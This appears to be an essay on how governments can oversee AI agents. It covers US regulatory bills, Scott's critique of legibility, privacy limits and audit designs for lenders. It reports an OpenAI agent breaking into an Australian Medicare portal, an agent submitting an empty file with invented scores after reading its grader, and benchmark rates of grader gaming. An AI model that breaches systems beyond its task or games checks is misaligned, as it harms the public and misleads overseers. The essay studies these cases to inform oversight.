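By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for a federal regulator of the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

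| Proposal | What the government could examine | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Models, through evaluations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Models, through evaluations | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models, and work inside AI companies, where it would place evaluators | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties; most measures would take 18 months to start |

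The SAFE AI Act would give the government the closest view. Its evaluators would have legal authority to see some of what METR saw at Anthropic by invitation.

Congress may not get to see the information that a regulator has about an AI model. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that officials would not disclose details of the framework. If they also kept the details from Congress, legislators could know that the government had tested a model but not what the tests covered or what counted as failing. Congress can subpoena documents,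 but presidents sometimes claim executive privilege to withhold them, and the dispute can last longer than the model stays in use.

Australia's parliament had more success getting records, though it got them late. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

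*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, but waited another 29 days to email Services Australia. It used an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email, 92 days after the breach itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems.

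OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government was responsible for nine days of it. On 23 November, 157 days after the breach, a minister released almost 100 pages of correspondence because a senator, Fatima Payman, had asked for it. Ordinary "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints, would probably never have caught the breach, because no patient had noticed any harm to complain about. The government depended on the company that had caused the breach to report it.

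### Questions for an agency that uses agents

A committee with one morning to question an agency could start with these.

1. Which decisions do your agents make without a person's approval, and who outside the agency has checked the list? The committee should ask for the number of decisions as well, because a list of system names doesn't show which ones matter.
2. Which law allows you to make these decisions this way, and may we see all the legal advice, including drafts? Robodebt might have ended years earlier if somebody had got a full answer.
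3. How often are the agents wrong, and how do you know? A useful answer gives the size of a random sample, who drew it and who reviewed it. "We have received few complaints" is not an error rate.
4. What happens to someone who doesn't reply to a letter? If the agents treat silence as proof, people who are ill or have moved house will lose money they are entitled to.
5. How many people appealed last year, how many won, and what did you change afterwards? If claimants won 600 of 1,000 appeals and the agency changed nothing, it is probably repeating the same mistakes with people who never appealed.
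6. What have you changed in the agents since we last met, and which tests did you repeat? The committee should compare the answer with the version records.
7. Can you reconstruct one decision for us by Friday? Staff from the audit office should choose the case at random and protect the person's identity. They should also check at least one important fact with somebody outside the agency.
8. What have the auditor and the ombudsman asked for that you have not given them? The committee should put the same question to the auditor and the ombudsman separately.
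9. Who can stop the agents tonight, and how would people get their benefits tomorrow? The agency should name an official and give the date of its last drill.

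## Deciding how much the state should be able to see

Inventories, logs, tests and daily data feeds let officials see more. Legible countries tend to collect more tax and have lower infant mortality, but that doesn't mean a state should see everything. Officials can damage an activity by making it easier to measure, and records of an agent's decisions also contain information about the people it made decisions about.

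### Scott's argument against simplification

The best-known argument against making society legible is Scott's, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials cannot take in the whole of a complicated activity, so they record the few features that serve their purpose.
2. They then use their power to make the activity resemble the record, because uniform things are easier to count and manage.
3. This destroys practical knowledge and other unrecorded features on which the results depended.
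4. The activity therefore gets worse in the end, even by the officials' own measure.

Scott's model for this process is the scientific forestry of late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Peasants used the old forests for grazing, firewood, bedding, food and medicines, but the treasury cared mainly about income from timber. Wood was running short, so foresters began measuring it. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail of the matching colour in every tree, then used the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians then calculated how much timber a standard tree would yield at each size and age.

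So far the foresters had simplified the forest only on paper. Next they cleared the undergrowth and planted Norway spruce or Scots pine, all of one age, in straight rows, so that the real forest matched the tables. Peasants lost most of what the old forest had given them. The foresters did very well from the first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, but had losses with the second. A source Scott quotes puts the drop in production at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Scott's explanation is that the first trees had lived off soil the old forest had built up, and that clearing dead wood and undergrowth had removed much of the life that renewed that soil.

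The forest metaphor in Scott's book illustrates the premise that a result can depend on things nobody recorded. It fits the premise about practical knowledge less well, because fungi enrich the soil whether or not anyone understands them.

In a 1999 review, the political scientist David Laitin objected that Scott chose confirming cases from the whole of history and hardly weighed the others. Chile's land surveys, for example, did no obvious damage of this kind. The forestry figure also needs care. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) found that stands of spruce and beech were adding 10 to 30 per cent more volume than in 1960, mainly because of warming. The study did not compare first and second crops, so it does not refute Scott. But if the climate can change growth by that much, comparing one generation of trees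 with the next won't show how much of a decline comes from planting a single species.

Others accept that the disasters happened but dispute the cause. Scott held that the worst ones combined legibility with an overconfident faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* argues that he should have blamed authoritarianism first, and compares his list to naming an arsonist as just one of four causes of a wildfire. Russell Hardin blamed the failure of collective farming on bad incentives rather than the neglect of local knowledge. The political theorist Jacob Levy, in a letter published by Cato Unbound (2010), pointed out that Scott's planners often do learn much of what they need for their purposes.

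The point about authoritarianism is strong for human societies, but it helps less with AI agents. Peasants went on grazing animals and gathering firewood in the new forests, so the foresters could not fully carry out their plans. A lender can change all its agents overnight, and none will keep making a certain kind of loan because a colleague taught them to.

### When agents learn what examiners measure

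Suppose a supervisor grades the hypothetical lender on the share of its refusals that carry a complete reason from an approved list, and the lender trains its agents to raise that grade. A good loan officer might have lent to a farmer whose income arrives once a year. The agents learn to refuse such people because "insufficient monthly income" is on the list and always looks complete. If 200 of the 10,000 daily applicants have irregular incomes and 150 of them would have repaid, the lender turns away 150 good borrowers a day while its grade goes up. Its default figures won't show the mistake because they leave out refused applicants. After some years, the lender may have nobody who knows how to judge whether a farmer will repay.

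Regulators use year-end figures to score the world's largest banks on their importance to the financial system, and a higher score can mean a higher capital requirement. In *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) attribute about half of the year-end fall in banks' privately traded derivatives to this rule. The reduction is roughly 3 to 5 per cent of global activity. Poor data had kept earlier researchers from linking such falls to a particular rule, according to *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (2024), the working paper behind the estimate. The Basel Committee (2024), which sets international banking standards, responded by proposing to score banks on averages over the year.

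People did the same with much cruder measures. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute retells how the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners mixed good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for the better grade, at the farmers' expense. The essay also describes Chinese provincial officials who manipulated the statistics on which their superiors judged them. According to the essay, officials will keep manipulating their assessments if their superiors use AI to write them, because officials can influence the documents the AI reads.

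AI agents sometimes game their graders too. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. They took a shortcut in 0 to 13.9 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In one task, an agent running on DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build a prediction program and report its accuracy. The agent read the checking program, saw that the checker never opened the prediction program, and submitted an empty file with invented scores. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by trial and error from rewards. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but different later training, took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of runs. The two models differ in more than the use of rewards, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that training on rewards encourages shortcuts.

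Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested fourteen newer models on long engineering tasks and found attempts to game the grader in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3 per cent). No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. The tasks were different, so the lower rate doesn't prove that models have improved.

An agent can also comply in form only without any training on the measure. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) gave an older model invented banking cases and a written policy. When the model deferred a decision, 27 per cent of its explanations contained nothing useful to a human reviewer, for instance that a case needed more review because it was complex. This figure is based on few deferrals. Adding fixed rules outside the model cut it to 7 per cent, but the model's own explanations did not improve. The drop came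 mostly from the rules' standard explanations, which scored full marks by design.

The rest of the story about the farmer is conjecture. Nobody appears to have shown that training credit agents on a supervisor's measures makes them game those measures, or that a lender loses knowledge it needs as a result. The DeepSeek comparison makes the gaming plausible, but the claim about lost knowledge rests mainly on the analogy with forests. An easy precaution is to keep the examiner's checks away from the agents. In Thaman's tests, similar measures, such as removing access to grading files, cut the rate of shortcuts by about 88 per cent.

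### Records of agents are records of people

A log can show that an agent counted a paid-off car loan only if it contains the applicant's credit report. At 10,000 applications a day, the hypothetical lender would accumulate 2.5 million such files in a year of 250 working days. A supervisor that copied the full logs of 50 such lenders would receive 125 million files a year, containing payslips, addresses and debts, nearly all from people who had only applied for a loan.

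Alston and Carugati (2026) argue in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* that a democratic state needs limits on what it sees to stay capable. They use "opacity" to mean how much of people's affairs the state does not in fact see, whether because of law, technology or habit. People who expect monitoring censor themselves and withdraw from public life, and they may stop cooperating with officials. Since a state depends on voluntary cooperation to collect taxes and enforce laws, seeing more can eventually weaken it.

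The main worry is that state surveillance is easier to expand than to cut back. New ways of watching people arrive quickly, and courts and legislatures take years to respond. The US Congress passed the law behind the bulk collection of telephone records in October 2001 and replaced the programme with a narrower one in June 2015. New limits usually restrict future collection but leave existing data in place, and data that one agency gathers tends to reach others.

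Alston and Carugati accept that legislators and judges make some mistakes that favour privacy and others that favour surveillance. But a mistake that favours privacy is easy to reverse, while nobody can make an agency forget what it has copied. Suppose lawmakers make 100 mistakes of each kind, and later reverse 80 of those that favoured privacy but only 20 of those that favoured surveillance. Then 20 mistakes favouring privacy and 80 favouring surveillance will remain, even though the lawmakers had no bias. The imbalance grows faster if new technology arrives faster.

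They object to letting the agencies that benefit from seeing more decide how much the state can see. They do not list areas that the state must never look into. A country could legitimately choose extensive surveillance, as long as it did so through open debate, legislation and the courts.

Their examples come mostly from American policing and intelligence, and financial supervision doesn't always follow the pattern. The SEC, for example, let the exchanges strip customers' identities from the consolidated audit trail. A bank's claim to privacy is also much weaker than a citizen's, because the bank applied for a licence and agreed to be inspected.

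### The danger of a state that cannot see

In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond starts from the opposite danger, that the state will be too weak. In medieval Europe, he writes, liberty mostly meant a great estate's freedom to run its own affairs. Individual rights came later, with central governments strong enough to apply the same law to everyone. Weakening the state therefore doesn't necessarily make people freer.

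Hammond expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the societies they govern, partly because companies adopt it faster than governments do and partly because constitutions restrain only the state. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, for example, the US Constitution would let a suspect refuse the test, but an employer could run it secretly on a video of a job interview. Part of his remedy is for governments to use AI themselves. He does not argue for total visibility, though, and warns that a strong state could monopolise AI and become an "all-seeing Leviathan".

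The economist Brad DeLong gives a much older example in *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010), his reply to Scott in Cato Unbound. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that powerful men were taking soldiers from the army and employing them privately. Flavius Apion, one of the great landlords, had also headed the emperor's administration. Anoup, a legally free tenant, called himself Apion's "wretched slave" in a letter begging for mercy over a debt. The emperor could not see what happened on such estates, and this benefited Apion far more than Anoup.

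Hammond's forecast is uncertain. Financial firms have adopted generative AI faster than their supervisors have, but in June 2026 the US government got Anthropic's two most advanced models switched off within hours. The historical point is more certain, and it fits most of what Alston and Carugati want. Justinian needed to know how many armed men Apion kept, which he could have learned without reading every tenant's letters. A bank supervisor has a harder task, because it can't tell whether a lender treats applicants properly without learning something about the applicants.

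### Showing compliance without revealing everything

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate reports | Rates of approval, default and complaint across the whole operation | Whether a particular decision was right, or whether the lender counted honestly |
| Sealed logs opened by court order | What the log recorded about a case that somebody already suspects | Problems that nobody suspects, and entries that were false from the start |
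| Cryptographic proofs | That every record in a fixed set satisfies an exact rule | Whether the records are true and complete, or the rule is a good one |

Aggregate reports can still expose people. If a report lists one refusal in a village, the neighbours may guess whose it was. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to the totals. If $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of records that differ by one person, the chance of publishing any given set of results $S$ must satisfy

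$$P(S \mid D) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(S \mid D').$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including a person's record changes the chance of any result by about 10 per cent at most, so a reader learns very little about that person. For a simple count, the lender can do this by adding noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$, or 10. An error of 10 hardly matters in a total of 5,000 refusals, but it makes the figure for a small village useless.

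With sealed logs, the lender keeps the full records encrypted and sends the supervisor only a digital fingerprint of each day's log. If a court later orders the lender to open part of the log, the fingerprint shows whether anyone has changed it. The court would need its own copy of the key in case the lender refused or lost it, which would give thieves a second copy to steal. Requiring a court's approval also does not always restrict the state much. Alston and Carugati report that the secret court overseeing American intelligence renewed the telephone records programme more than thirty times, under fourteen judges, before the public learned of it in 2013.

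A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender could lock its records with a cryptographic commitment, so that it can't alter them later, and prove that every applicant it refused for high debts had recorded debts above 40 per cent of income. The supervisor could then check all the refusals without seeing anyone's finances. But the wrongful refusal of 3 March would pass, because the recorded debts included the paid-off car loan. The supervisor would also need the credit bureau's count of enquiries to catch any applications the lender had left out. A requirement to treat customers fairly is too vague for this kind of proof.

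Alston and Carugati welcome such tools but warn that because each check intrudes so little, people may stop objecting, and the state may end up checking things the public would have preferred to keep private.

### Full logs or a sample at the hypothetical lender

Suppose the supervisor must choose between copying the full logs of all 10,000 daily decisions and reading a random sample of 12 a day, leaving the rest sealed. One decision in 1,000 breaks a rule, so there are 2,500 breaches a year.

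With the full logs, an AI tool that catches 90 per cent of breaches would find 2,250. It would cost $250,000 a year at ten cents a decision, plus the wages of four or five examiners to check its alerts. Reviewing the sample of 3,000 decisions a year takes about 1,000 hours and would find about three breaches. That is enough to show something is wrong, but it leaves nearly everyone affected without a remedy.

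The sealed logs can reveal some of the remaining breaches. If two of the three breaches came from outdated credit reports, the supervisor could order the lender to search its own logs for the same fault and ask a court to unseal the matching files. If the search found 1,500 more breaches, the supervisor would have read 4,500 files in all, fewer than one in 500, and over half of the people wronged could get a remedy. Roughly 1,000 breaches with other causes would remain hidden.

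Full logs create problems besides the loss of privacy. The supervisor's copy would attract hackers, and the lender could learn from 10,000 graded decisions a day how to satisfy the supervisor's tool. Having the records also doesn't mean the supervisor can understand them. *The Khipu Problem* (2026), whose title refers to the knotted cords on which the Incas kept records, argues that the hardest problem in governing distributed AI systems is whether institutions can still read what the systems have done.

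The sample with sealed logs seems the better choice for credit decisions, but it would be a poor way to detect rare and serious breaches. If one payment in 100,000 went to a criminal group, a sample of 3,000 payments would have only a 3 per cent chance of including such a payment. The supervisor could therefore take a complete record of payments, with amounts and recipients, and leave the application files sealed.

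The legislature should set the terms of access, since the supervisor has an interest in seeing more and the lender in showing less. The law could fix the size of the sample, list the grounds for opening sealed logs, and give the supervisor full access for 90 days if the sample showed an unusually high breach rate. It could let applicants have their own files opened without going to court. It could also require the court to publish the number of files it opened each year. If that number rose from 1,500 to 500,000, legislators would have reason to ask whether sealing the logs still limited what the state could see.
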